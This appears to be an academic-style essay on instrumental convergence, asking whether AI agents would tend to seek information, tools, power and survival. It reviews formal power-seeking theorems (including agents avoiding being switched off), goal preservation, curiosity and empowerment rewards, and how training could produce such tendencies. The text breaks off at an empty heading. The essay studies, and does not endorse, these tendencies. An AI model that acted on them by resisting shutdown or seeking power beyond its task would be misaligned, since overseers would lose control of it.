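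Buying a dataset uses up resources. Suppose someone offers to tell the mining agent which site has the ore in exchange for some of its fuel. At a known site the agent gets 1.6 bars per unit of fuel, twice its average without the information, so it should be willing to trade up to 5 of its 10 units. If it traded 3, it would have 7 left and an expected output of 11.2 bars instead of 8. An observer who measured only the agent's resources would see them fall by 30% and might miss that its position had improved. If the agent bought the dataset only to resell it, the purchase would instead be a way of acquiring money.

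A stored library of skills can include information, technology, and self-improvement. Suppose the mining agent keeps a file of notes and tested routines. A note that the northern site has ore is information, and a new routine for lighting the furnace is technology. A checklist that stops the agent from wasting fuel has the same effect as self-improvement, but it counts as a change in the agent only if the file is part of the agent.

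Romer's contrast between a design and the ability to add suggests a practical test. If a different agent could use the routines in the file, they are like a design. Skills that exist only as changes throughout the first agent's own software, and can't be transferred separately, are more like the ability to add. Researchers should state where they draw the boundary of the agent, because the same behaviour may count as toolmaking under one definition and self-improvement under another.

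### A model that treats technology as a resource

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote one of the first mathematical models of convergent subgoals. Their model divides the universe into separate regions, each with its own state. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it picks the strategy with the highest utility.

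Most of their results concern a region that the agent doesn't care about. They define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point also produces something extra. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any resources from that region, every optimal strategy takes some resources from the region. This also holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to the agent.

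Their example is a universe of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or permanently disordered. Disordering a bit yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region of four 0s and not about a neighbouring region of four bits. If it left the neighbouring region alone, it would have to disorder two of its own 0s to change the other two into 1s. If it disorders all four neighbouring bits instead, it can change all four of its own 0s into 1s.

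Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, and compares this to how he grinds coffee beans every morning. He also points out that the value placed on each region is an input to the model. Designers would presumably place a high value on the region where people live, and the agent would then move resources into it. But in the bit universe, an agent that values a region highly still fills it with 1s, whatever pattern its inhabitants prefer. The designers would have to get the agent to value what people want there, and the model does not show how difficult that would be.

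The model can represent technology, but only as one of the resources. For instance, the agent might need to hold an item called "furnace" before it could turn fuel into 3 bars instead of 2. The theorems then apply to acquiring furnaces as they do to acquiring fuel. However, the agent can't assign the same item to two regions at once, so a furnace design would be as rival as the furnace itself. Someone using the model could add an action that copies designs, but would need a separate one for every nonrival item.

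The theorems' conditions also fit many inventions poorly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate a "cheap lunch" with solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Yet their formal definition requires every step to return all the resources put into it, so a plan that uses up energy first and recovers it later doesn't qualify. The tool in the earlier break-even example wouldn't qualify either if building it used up fuel. If building it took only time, the agent would lose no utility, because utility depends only on the final state, not on how long the agent takes to reach it.

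The model leaves out learning. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, and a strategy is a fixed list of actions, so nothing it observes can change what it does next. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes the agent more or less omniscient. In the ore example, it would know the right site from the start and would never use fuel for a survey. It would also know which inventions work, so it would never need to search for a design or test one. They suggest that a model of agents with limited reasoning might reveal further convergent subgoals, including gaining computing power, becoming more rational, and learning logical truths that are hard to compute. Modeling an agent that has to find out where the ore is would require a different extension, in which the agent makes observations and its later actions depend on them.

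## Does usefulness for most goals mean agents will pursue them?

People often don't pursue things that would help them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his goals, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take more time than the wealth is worth to him and could fail. He therefore divides Bostrom's thesis into the claim that things such as technology and resources would be valuable for most agents to have, and the claim that it would be rational for most agents to pursue them. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and only the second predicts what an agent will do.

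Getting from value to pursuit takes an argument with several premises. For knowledge and tools, it runs:

1. Knowledge and tools raise the chance of success for most goals.
2. For most goals, no rival strategy does better than one that includes getting them.
3. The agent can recognize this, or learn to act as if it did.
4. The agent chooses by consequences, over a long enough horizon.

If all four assumptions hold, the agent will tend to seek knowledge and tools. Philosophers and computer scientists have disputed each assumption, but mostly in debates about power, resources or survival. Only some of their objections apply equally to learning and invention.

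### Counting goals by shuffling rewards

Arbital suggested making "most goals" precise by counting short computer programs. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) instead counts the rearrangements of any given assignment of rewards to states.

Suppose a robot can either enter a storeroom and stay there forever, or enter a lab, where it can stay or move on to a garden. It can never go back. The three places yield rewards of 3, 2 and 1 per step, in an unknown order. In four of the six possible orders, the best place is the lab or the garden, so the robot will enter the lab if it cares enough about the future to put up with one step there.

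The general theorem compares two actions that each lead somewhere the agent could not otherwise go. If, after relabelling states, one action leaves open every option the other does and possibly more, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour it as favour the other. Turner and colleagues apply this to being switched off, which leaves an agent in a single state forever. They define a state's power as roughly the reward an agent could expect to collect from then on, averaged over the rewards it might have. If each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best available reward averages 1/2 with one state to choose from, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three.

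The best policy sometimes leads to less power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a case where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. The same numbers apply to a traveller choosing between a main road that leads to two towns and a detour that leads to those two and one more. The detour offers more options, but it is worth taking only if the extra town is the best. Many tools are like this detour. Building a workshop that lets an agent do everything it could already do, plus one new thing, wastes time for every goal that doesn't need the new thing.

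The theorem doesn't apply to learning. Its agent sees the true state, knows how the environment works, and follows the best policy for it, so the robot has no reason to look into the garden before choosing. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) acknowledge in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the real world is not fully observable.

Toolmaking fits the theorem a little better, since a tool can let an agent reach states it couldn't reach before. But the theorem concerns choices that close off alternatives, and an agent that works by hand today can usually still make the tool tomorrow. Turner and colleagues also have results for agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future. Spending a finite time building doesn't lower that average, which removes the main reason not to build.

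### Drawing desires at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about its desires. He models this by drawing a value for each possible world at random, independently of the others. A world includes what Sia does as well as how things turn out, so Sia may like or dislike surveying a mine for its own sake.

Gallow proves that in a one-off decision between any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With more acts available, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others, but none can be ruled out. If Sia can survey the mine, build a better drill or start digging, there is at least a 25 per cent chance that it will start digging. Gallow concludes that we should not think Sia more likely than not to choose technological innovation, cognitive enhancement, resources or survival.

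He does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve its own desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. The bias against chance may count against invention, since nobody can fully predict what a new technology will do. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it still has. Their objection doesn't extend to learning, because an agent that keeps its goal but skips a useful survey has passed up a means to that goal.

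Two of Gallow's biases favour opposite choices when an agent can gather information. In the earlier example, a prize is in box A with probability 0.6 and otherwise in box B, and a free test is right 80 per cent of the time. One bias favours taking the test because the agent gets more choices, as it can respond differently to each result. The other favours skipping it because the agent can't predict the result, so taking the test leaves more to chance. If every combination of test result, box opened and prize location has its own value, as does every combination of box and location without a test, and all these values are drawn independently from the same bell curve, the agent would take the test about 53 per cent of the time.

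An agent that cares only about whether it gets the prize would take the test every time, even if it wanted to avoid the prize, since it could open the box the test pointed away from. The difference between 53 and 100 per cent comes entirely from whether the agent has desires about the steps as well as the result.

Gallow has a good reason to include the steps. If Sia most wants to calculate the digits of pi, we shouldn't assume that it is indifferent to interrupting the calculation. But if every detail of every possible history has its own unrelated value, Sia's desires hardly resemble a goal such as making paperclips or curing malaria. An agent with that kind of goal is indifferent to most differences between worlds, including most differences in the steps it took, unless they affect the result. Gallow's even odds therefore apply to agents with much less orderly desires than the agents in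 Bostrom's examples.

### Information as a wider range of possible results

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also assumes that we know nothing about an agent's goals, but he assumes that the agent cares only about final outcomes. He treats any assignment of utilities to outcomes as equally likely as its rearrangements, rules out no assignment in advance, and assumes that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about.

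Tarsney proves that if one option gives an agent everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the option with the wider range. If the wider range extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, the agent will choose the wider range with probability 1.

In the box example, information widens the range of probabilities with which the agent can get the prize. Without the test, the agent can achieve any probability between 0.4 and 0.6, by opening B, opening A or choosing at random between them. With the test, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. The wider range is better whether the agent wants the prize or wants to avoid it. If the prize is in A with probability 0.9, the range is 0.1 to 0.9 with or without the test, so the test is worthless.

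Tarsney connects his results to Good's theorem and counts information among the things they show to be convergent. His work supports the case for learning more directly than any other formal work on power-seeking. It also implies that an agent will accept some small loss or risk to widen its range in every direction. A tool that an agent gets without giving anything up, and can ignore, would widen its range in the same way.

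But most choices involve a trade-off. An agent that spends a day on a survey gives up whatever it could have done only by starting that day, so neither option makes possible everything the other does. Tarsney accepts that these strict comparisons will rarely, if ever, rank real options. He regards the comparisons as useful idealizations, much as Good's theorem is informative even though information is almost never free.

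He also proves that no measure of power could both rank every pair of options and predict what random agents will choose. A version of his proof involves four possible outcomes and two machines, a blocker and a booster. The blocker can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The booster can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with the blocker | With the booster |
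|---|---|---|
| Happy with every outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Happy with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't tell which machine more agents would choose unless we know how many of them are easy to please. Both kinds of agent would prefer either machine to a random draw among the four outcomes, so the premises can hold for "get some useful tool" even when they fail for each particular tool.

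Tarsney expects his results to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be useful for almost any goal, so the knowledge and tools that lead to it would be worth acquiring. He thinks instrumental convergence may have relatively little predictive value in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good options.

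### Useful compared with what?

Sharadin concludes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. If promoting a goal meant making success more likely than doing nothing would, then doing nothing could never promote a goal. But it does promote the goal of a job applicant who will get the job if he does nothing and lose it if he sends a follow-up message.

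A harmless claim can sound alarming if it leaves out what an option is being compared with. A man called Brett is more likely to achieve almost any goal by eating people than by eating poison. Saying only that "Brett has a reason to eat people" would be misleading, because he is unlikely ever to face that choice. Similarly, almost any agent does better with extreme resources than with none, but an agent can usually get moderate resources instead. Sharadin, for example, is as likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum at the corner store with $1 as with $1 million.

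This objection applies to knowledge and tools as much as to money. Someone who wants to buy gum needs to know where the shop is but gains nothing by studying its suppliers. Learning a little helps with most goals, but learning much more helps only with some. An agent with a modest goal might still keep checking its work, as Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips does. Sharadin could accept this, since he suspects that reasons of this sort are usually extremely weak.

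His argument weakens claims about danger more than claims about learning. Bostrom's warning depends on agents wanting extreme amounts of resources, but an agent that only finds out where a shop is, or only makes one simple tool, would still be an example of convergence on learning or creating technology.

### Goals that nobody drew at random

We can use a count of possible goals to predict what actual agents will pursue only if their goals resemble a random draw. Thorstad, who raised five challenges to the leading power-seeking theorems in 2024, illustrates this in his 2026 paper with his own values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, far more rearrangements of his values favour crime, but he is hardly more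 likely to commit one.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how we divide the possibilities into states. Suppose we replace the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where an agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents tend to go there. Unless we can make dangerous agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, the number of available states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The same problem affects tools. A machine that can paint a fence in a million barely distinguishable shades adds a million states, but few goals would make it worth building.

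Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a partial reply. Training rewards an agent only in the situations it meets, so many different reward functions fit its training equally well. Suppose an agent was never switched off in training and then faces a new situation where it could be. Krakovna and Kramár show that, under certain assumptions, we can swap the reward for being switched off with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly, without changing any reward it received in training. We may therefore have to treat the part of its goals that training left open as a random draw, even if we can't treat all of its goals that way.

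Thorstad expects this open part to shrink as systems train on a wider range of material, much as people with a broad education make fewer gross mistakes about what others want. He notes that many well-known examples of goals that generalized badly come from very simple systems, such as an agent that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened. The disagreement is partly about how capable systems generalize, and we can't settle that with a theorem or an analogy with upbringing.

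For learning and invention, it may matter less whether goals are random, because we can look at the tasks people give to agents. A research assistant needs to look things up to be useful, but a bottle-filling machine can work without learning anything new. If people mostly build capable agents for difficult and varied work, knowledge and tools could benefit a larger share of actual agents than of all possible agents.

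Thorstad's other main point is that an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the rest to one of them. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He does hope to be paid every month, and ordinary learning is more like that, since most of it harms nobody.

An agent's other values more often affect how it learns than whether it learns. For example, a lawyer who receives her opponent's private letter by mistake may return it unread but still study the published cases. Tarsney allows that an agent might similarly be so averse to seeking power that no benefit would outweigh the aversion, so nobody could be certain what it would do. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the overall tendency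 to seek power remains. However, designers may deliberately make an agent averse to some kinds of information.

### Noticing the benefit and looking far enough ahead

By definition, an optimal policy includes a geological survey whenever one is worthwhile, but real agents can miss the opportunity. An agent that has never heard of geological surveys can't consider whether one would be worthwhile. Others, like the language models in *AllocBench*, can do the calculation but don't act on the result.

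Turner and Tadepalli show that agents can tend towards power without being optimal. They consider decision procedures that range from optimal to random, including some that learn by interacting with an environment. The tendency depends on the procedure being retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. If one direction leads to a large set of outcomes and another leads to a small set, more settings will send the agent towards the large set.

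If an agent starts work immediately whatever its goal, changing the goal changes what it works on but never makes it investigate first. Such an agent is not retargetable in this respect. The premise that an agent can recognize the benefit of investigating therefore doesn't require perfect reasoning, but it does require more than a fixed habit. At a minimum, investigating must be something the agent might do, and whether it does so must depend on its goal.

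Even an agent that sees the benefit of advanced technology may not have time to develop it. Gallow supposes that Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology would be irrational because it would delay the delivery. A long series of deliveries would give Sia a reason to prepare only if its goal included later deliveries too.

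Krakovna and Kramár's result also depends on how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. An agent can collect the reward for being switched off only once but can collect the reward for another state repeatedly, and the repeated reward is worth more only if that weight is high enough. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that highly capable AI systems will probably develop broadly scoped goals and that many goals encourage power-seeking. If so, many of the same systems would have reason to learn and invent. But the claim about broadly scoped goals is a prediction about what training produces, so it can't be inferred from the usefulness of knowledge and tools.

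### A reason and a decisive reason

An agent can have a reason to do something and a stronger reason not to. Suppose an ambulance driver can check the traffic before she sets off. The check takes 60 seconds and saves an average of 40 seconds on the journey. The 40 seconds are a reason to check, but the 60 seconds outweigh them, so she should leave at once. If she will make ten journeys along the same roads before the traffic changes, one check saves an average of 400 seconds, so she should check.

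Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the distinction to power. An AI system might want power, but not enough to destroy humanity for it. Similarly, a state may seek power without wiping out every competitor, because it gives at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to learning, though the opposing reason is more often delay or expense than harm to others.

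Even a real tendency may rarely affect behavior. Gallow notes that people asked to pick a number between one and one billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to say either. Similarly, an agent might be more inclined to investigate than its designers expected and still start nearly every job without investigating first.

If the ambulance driver leaves without checking, she may have decided that checking would take too long, failed to realize that it would help, or be someone who never checks. If she starts checking once it saves more time than it takes, she was already weighing the reason to check when she left without checking.

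## How training could produce these tendencies, and in what order

A program that dispatches ambulances might check the traffic for any of three reasons. It may have learned from records of human dispatchers that they usually check at that point. Training may have reinforced checking because journeys went better after it. Or the program may predict what a check would achieve and choose it on that basis. The behaviour would look the same in each case on an ordinary day but could differ on an unusual one, and each kind of checking might appear at a different stage of training.

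### Knowledge and habits from predicting text

Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. To predict well, the model has to learn a lot. As Michaud, Liu and colleagues point out in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), predicting a conversation between two physicists requires knowing a lot of physics. Continuing "2534 + 7261 =" requires the ability to add, since memorizing every possible sum would be far too inefficient.

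A model can gain all of this knowledge without seeking any of it, but its training text also shows people seeking information and making tools. In thousands of forum threads, programmers read the error log before changing the code, or write a short script to avoid a tedious job. A model that predicts such threads well can take the same steps when asked to fix a program. The LessWrong user tailcalled (2022), in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, suggests that imitating people works well partly because instrumental convergence applies to people too. Human behaviour already includes many of the steps that help with most goals.

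A model trained this way therefore starts any later training with a fair chance of looking things up, although it has not yet been rewarded for doing so. But the habit is suited to human limits. The model might skip a thousand-page manual that it could read in a minute, because people skip manuals that would take them a week to read.

### Looking that pays off

Reinforcement learning can train an agent to gather information even if it is never rewarded for the information itself. For instance, a delivery program that at first opens a map only by chance will open it more often if it receives more reward on the trips when it does. The same process can strengthen tool use. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, agents trained only to hide or to find each other learned to use boxes and ramps.

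Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions for an agent to learn to explore without being rewarded for exploration itself. The environment must recur, so that what the agent learns stays useful. The agent must have a memory. And training must credit an early action with rewards that arrive much later. To test these conditions, they trained a small language model on two tasks that did not reward exploration. In the first, the model chose among three slot machines, each with its own fixed chance of paying out. After every round there was a 1/n chance that a new set of machines would replace the old one, so a larger n kept knowledge useful for longer. In the second, the model had to find a goal on a grid without falling into holes, and earned more the sooner it arrived.

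The table gives the agent's score on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the play of an agent that already knows the best choice.

| Average rounds before the environment changes | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

With 30 rounds on average, the agent scored higher on the slot machines than Thompson sampling (0.61), a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one. Limiting the model's memory to its last 32 tokens (units that record actions, observations and rewards), instead of 1,024, lowered its slot-machine score to about −0.05. In the grid, a limit of 64 tokens lowered the score to zero.

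These scores are only indirect evidence of how much an agent explores, so a low score doesn't show that the agent stopped exploring. An agent that forgets everything, or whose machines change every round, would score badly however much it explored, because it could never use what it found.

In the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts trained some agents to count only the reward from the current round. On the slot machines, these agents still varied their choices at first, varied them less as they gained experience, and scored about as well as before. This is surprising because the theorem on myopic agents showed that an agent that cares only about immediate outcomes needs no model of its environment, which might suggest that it wouldn't explore either. In the grid, ignoring later rounds lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

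Rentschler and Roberts attribute the slot-machine result to something like Thompson sampling. An agent that is unsure which machine is best, and whose choices reflect that uncertainty, will try several of them and gain information as a by-product. It would not give up even a small reward for a test that could help only in later rounds, although its behavior looks like information seeking to an observer.

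### Planning to look

A planner whose world model includes maps can work out that opening one would probably shorten the trip, so it can open the map on its first journey, before any reward has strengthened the habit. Tailcalled expects such reasoning to be widespread in capable systems, because the same approach of observing, modelling and searching for a solution works on so many problems. However, finding the exact best plan takes far too much computation for almost any real task, so a practical planner has to break the task into smaller problems and rely on shortcuts that suit its environment. It may have learned those shortcuts by reinforcement or from text, so a real system is likely to combine planning, reinforcement and learning from text.

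One way to tell them apart is to change how useful it is to look. Suppose the delivery program learns that its map is ten years out of date. A planner immediately stops opening the map, unless an old map is still better than none. A program with a reinforced habit keeps opening it until enough bad trips have weakened the habit. A program that imitates human drivers stops if the drivers in its training text would have stopped.

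### How looking can become valuable in itself

Humans and other animals also investigate when they expect no benefit from it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review experiments in which hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

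Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in the motive to explore. The psychologist Clark Hull's theory could explain exploring without any separate curiosity. It holds that animals are born with a few basic drives, such as hunger, and come to like whatever has regularly preceded their satisfaction, so a rat would enjoy exploring because exploring used to lead to food. But children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with food. A learned liking also fades unless the original reward keeps following it, whereas the appeal of exploring lasts.

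Arbital traces human curiosity to the order in which our abilities evolved. Our ancestors learned by reinforcement for a long time before they could plan. An animal that can't calculate how useful a fact will be may do better if it enjoys finding things out. Its descendants may keep that enjoyment after they become able to plan.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used simulations to show why evolution might favour such a motive. They separated fitness, a count of whatever matters for reproduction, from reward, the signal an agent learns from during its life. They then searched for the reward function that gave the highest average fitness across many environments.

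In one simulation, an agent gained fitness only from being well fed, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. Food was in one corner of a grid and water in another. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalized thirst. The penalty had to be moderate, because agents with a much larger one spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

Another simulation produced behavior closer to curiosity. The grid contained two boxes, and an agent had to open a closed box and eat immediately, before the prey inside escaped. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward when it had just opened a box (−0.01) than when it hadn't (−0.05). Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives running between the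 boxes and opening them without getting any food. When food appeared, they were ready to eat it. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

The later paper by Singh and colleagues adds a bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors and can't see a worm until reaching it. Whenever the bird eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird plans with a world model based on the false assumption that the bird can see everything relevant. The table shows the average number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

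| What the bird's reward depends on | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (the bird moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a larger weight on actions it hasn't taken recently | 408.7 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it got stuck, because its model predicted food where it had eaten before. A reward for unfamiliar actions made it search the corridors systematically. This reward compensated for a flaw in the bird's model. A bird that could remember which corridors it had checked and plan accordingly would have needed the reward less. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion. In the economists' account, an agent that fully understood the world would have the most descendants if it valued only descendants, but among agents that understand less, evolution can favor those that value intermediate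 steps such as eating.

These simulations show that a reward for looking can be useful, but they don't show that evolution or AI training would produce one. Singh and colleagues searched a list of candidates in which they had already included box-opening and recency. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) come closer to natural selection by simulating a population of agents that inherit reward functions and have more children if they keep up their energy. However, they study rewards for food and movement, not for information.

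Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the policy but not the reward function, so it has no direct counterpart to evolution creating a new reward. It could still leave a system with a habit of investigating that persists after it stops being useful. Something closer to inherited curiosity would arise if developers tried many reward functions and kept whichever produced the most capable systems.

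### Rewards for surprise and control

Developers can also encourage exploration deliberately through an intrinsic reward, which is a training reward for something other than success at the task. In one common version, the agent predicts what its action will lead to, and its reward is the size of its error. As its world model improves, familiar places become predictable and stop producing reward, so the agent moves on to less familiar ones.

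In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents this way in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received no points during training and no signal that a game had ended. Even so, agents trained with one version of the method outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, longer play produces more complicated patterns of bricks, while losing returns the agent to a wall it has seen many times. An agent that seeks surprise therefore tries to keep the ball in play.

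Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games partly because designers arrange new sights to lead players forward. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than agents acting at random. Curiosity can still help when a task's reward is hard to find. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last, agents trained on that reward alone never found it, but most agents given an added curiosity reward learned to reach it every time.

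The weakness of this method is that an agent may keep returning to something it can never predict. Burda and colleagues put a television in the maze and gave the agent a button that switched it to a random channel. Every press produced a surprise, and learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace surprise rewards to two 1991 papers by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. One paid for the prediction error itself, and the other for the fall in error after a single training step. Bhaskara and Wang's own reward is

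current prediction error − error expected to remain after training

Suppose an agent's predictions about a lamp have an error of 0.8, which practice would reduce to 0.1, and its predictions about a television have an error of 0.9, which practice would never reduce. If the agent is rewarded for raw error, it gets more reward from the television. Bhaskara and Wang's reward subtracts the error that would remain after practice, so it is 0.7 for the lamp and 0 for the television. Since nobody knows the remaining error in advance, a second network learns to estimate it, which is usually easier than learning to predict the event itself. In a small grid world with both learnable and random events, agents with this reward learned more accurate world models faster than agents rewarded for raw error or for visiting rarely seen places.

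Even a perfect version of this reward differs from the value of information. An agent would receive it for learning the wallpaper pattern in every room of a hotel, even if that could not change any of its decisions.

Another intrinsic reward, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, pays for control. They called the quantity empowerment and defined it as the most information that an agent's actions can carry to its own later observations:

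empowerment = max I(A; S), over all ways of choosing the actions A

Here S is what the agent observes afterwards, and I measures how much the observation reveals about the actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach 8 places has an empowerment of 3 bits. A key that opens the way to 8 more places raises it to 4 bits. The random television adds little, because the agent can't choose what it will see.

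Empowerment therefore rewards tools more directly than surprise does, but it also rewards tools that few goals need. The fence-painting machine with a million shades, from Thorstad's objection to counting states, would raise the robot's empowerment to about 20 bits if the robot could tell the shades apart.

If an agent with one of these rewards explores or collects keys, this behavior isn't evidence for instrumental convergence, because its designers rewarded exploration or control directly. Testing the thesis requires an agent that is rewarded only for the task.

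### A rough prediction of the order

With only a task reward, reinforcement can strengthen a behaviour only after the agent has tried it. How strongly it does so then depends on how many tasks the behaviour helps with, how much it helps, and how soon the benefit arrives. A simple score multiplies these together:

score = chance of a try × share of tasks helped × gain × 0.95ᵈ

The gain is the behaviour's benefit minus its downsides, and d is the number of steps before the gain arrives. Each step of delay reduces the score by 5 per cent, because training links a reward less reliably to an action further in the past. The formula and the numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a published model.

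| Behaviour | Chance of a try | Share of tasks helped | Gain | Delay in steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking first | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.152 |
| Making a tool | 0.01 | 0.3 | 5 | 20 | 0.005 |
| Making a tool, after training on human text | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5 | 20 | 0.108 |

For an agent that starts from nothing, looking scores about 28 times as high as making a tool, even though a successful tool is worth five times as much. This is mainly because the agent hardly ever makes a tool by chance. It would have to pick a design, gather the parts, assemble them and use the result. If it had a 30 per cent chance of getting each step right, it would complete all four less than 1 per cent of the time.

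Prerequisites affect the score in the same way. An agent that doesn't know which part of a job is slow is unlikely to build the right tool for it, so it may have to investigate first. Once training has strengthened the tendency to investigate, the agent is more likely to build useful tools, and the score for building them rises. Investigation can also depend on tools, because an agent can't learn some facts without an instrument.

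Training on human text removes most of the difference between looking and toolmaking. The text includes examples of people writing scripts, so a language model may try writing one early on. Its score for toolmaking is then about 70 per cent of its score for looking, and small changes can reverse the order. Toolmaking would come first, with a score of 0.172, if the tool's gain were 8 instead of 5. It would also come first, by 0.245 to 0.158, if each step of delay reduced the value of a gain by 1 per cent instead of 5. The prediction that looking comes first is therefore much less certain for language models than for agents that learn from scratch.

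The score leaves out planning. A system that can predict the benefit of a tool doesn't have to discover toolmaking by accident first, so how likely it is to try this at random matters much less.

### Shared subtasks or simplicity

Tailcalled gives a more general reason to expect training to produce widely useful behaviour. According to "no free lunch" theorems, every method does equally well when averaged over all conceivable tasks. For example, an algorithm that does arithmetic correctly would do badly on a test that penalized correct answers. General intelligence is possible only because real tasks are not spread evenly over all conceivable tasks. Real tasks share subtasks, so a method that solves a shared subtask is useful for many of them.

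On this view, shared subtasks explain both general ability and instrumental convergence. If developers train a system on many real tasks, it should tend to acquire whatever those tasks have in common. Tailcalled applies this mainly to acquiring power, and also to algorithms, such as those that detect patterns in images. The argument fits learning about the environment at least as well, since nearly every task in an unfamiliar place begins with finding out what is there. But the argument is about what makes an ability useful in general, so it supports a claim about order only if training produces the most widely useful abilities first.

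In the comments on the post, Logan Zoellner objects that general intelligence rests on simplicity rather than on shared subtasks. Factoring large numbers and winning at Go have no subgoals in common, yet an algorithm that favours simple hypotheses would do better at both than one that tried every possible program without preference. Tailcalled replies that successful Go programs exploit structure shared within Go, where the same patterns of stones recur in many games. The methods for Go and for factoring are largely separate, as the shared-subtask view predicts, though both tasks need computing power.

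Both explanations could be right. A preference for simple hypotheses helps explain how a learner can generalize from limited experience, while shared subtasks explain which of its abilities it will use most often. But they suggest that skills will appear in different orders. If simplicity matters more, an easy skill should appear early even if it rarely helps, and toolmaking should come late because it is complicated. But if shared usefulness matters more, a difficult skill that helps with most tasks could appear before an easy one that helps with few.

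In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed more broadly that an agent maximizing reward in a rich enough environment would develop most of the abilities associated with intelligence, including knowledge and perception, because those abilities help it get reward. Critics objected that a single number may represent several competing aims poorly. In Singh's earlier simulations, the bird rewarded only for eating almost never ate, because its learning method was too weak to discover that it should search. So reward for the task may not be enough for a limited learner, even if it is for an ideal one. The hypothesis also doesn't specify which abilities would develop first.

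### Subgoals that require self-knowledge

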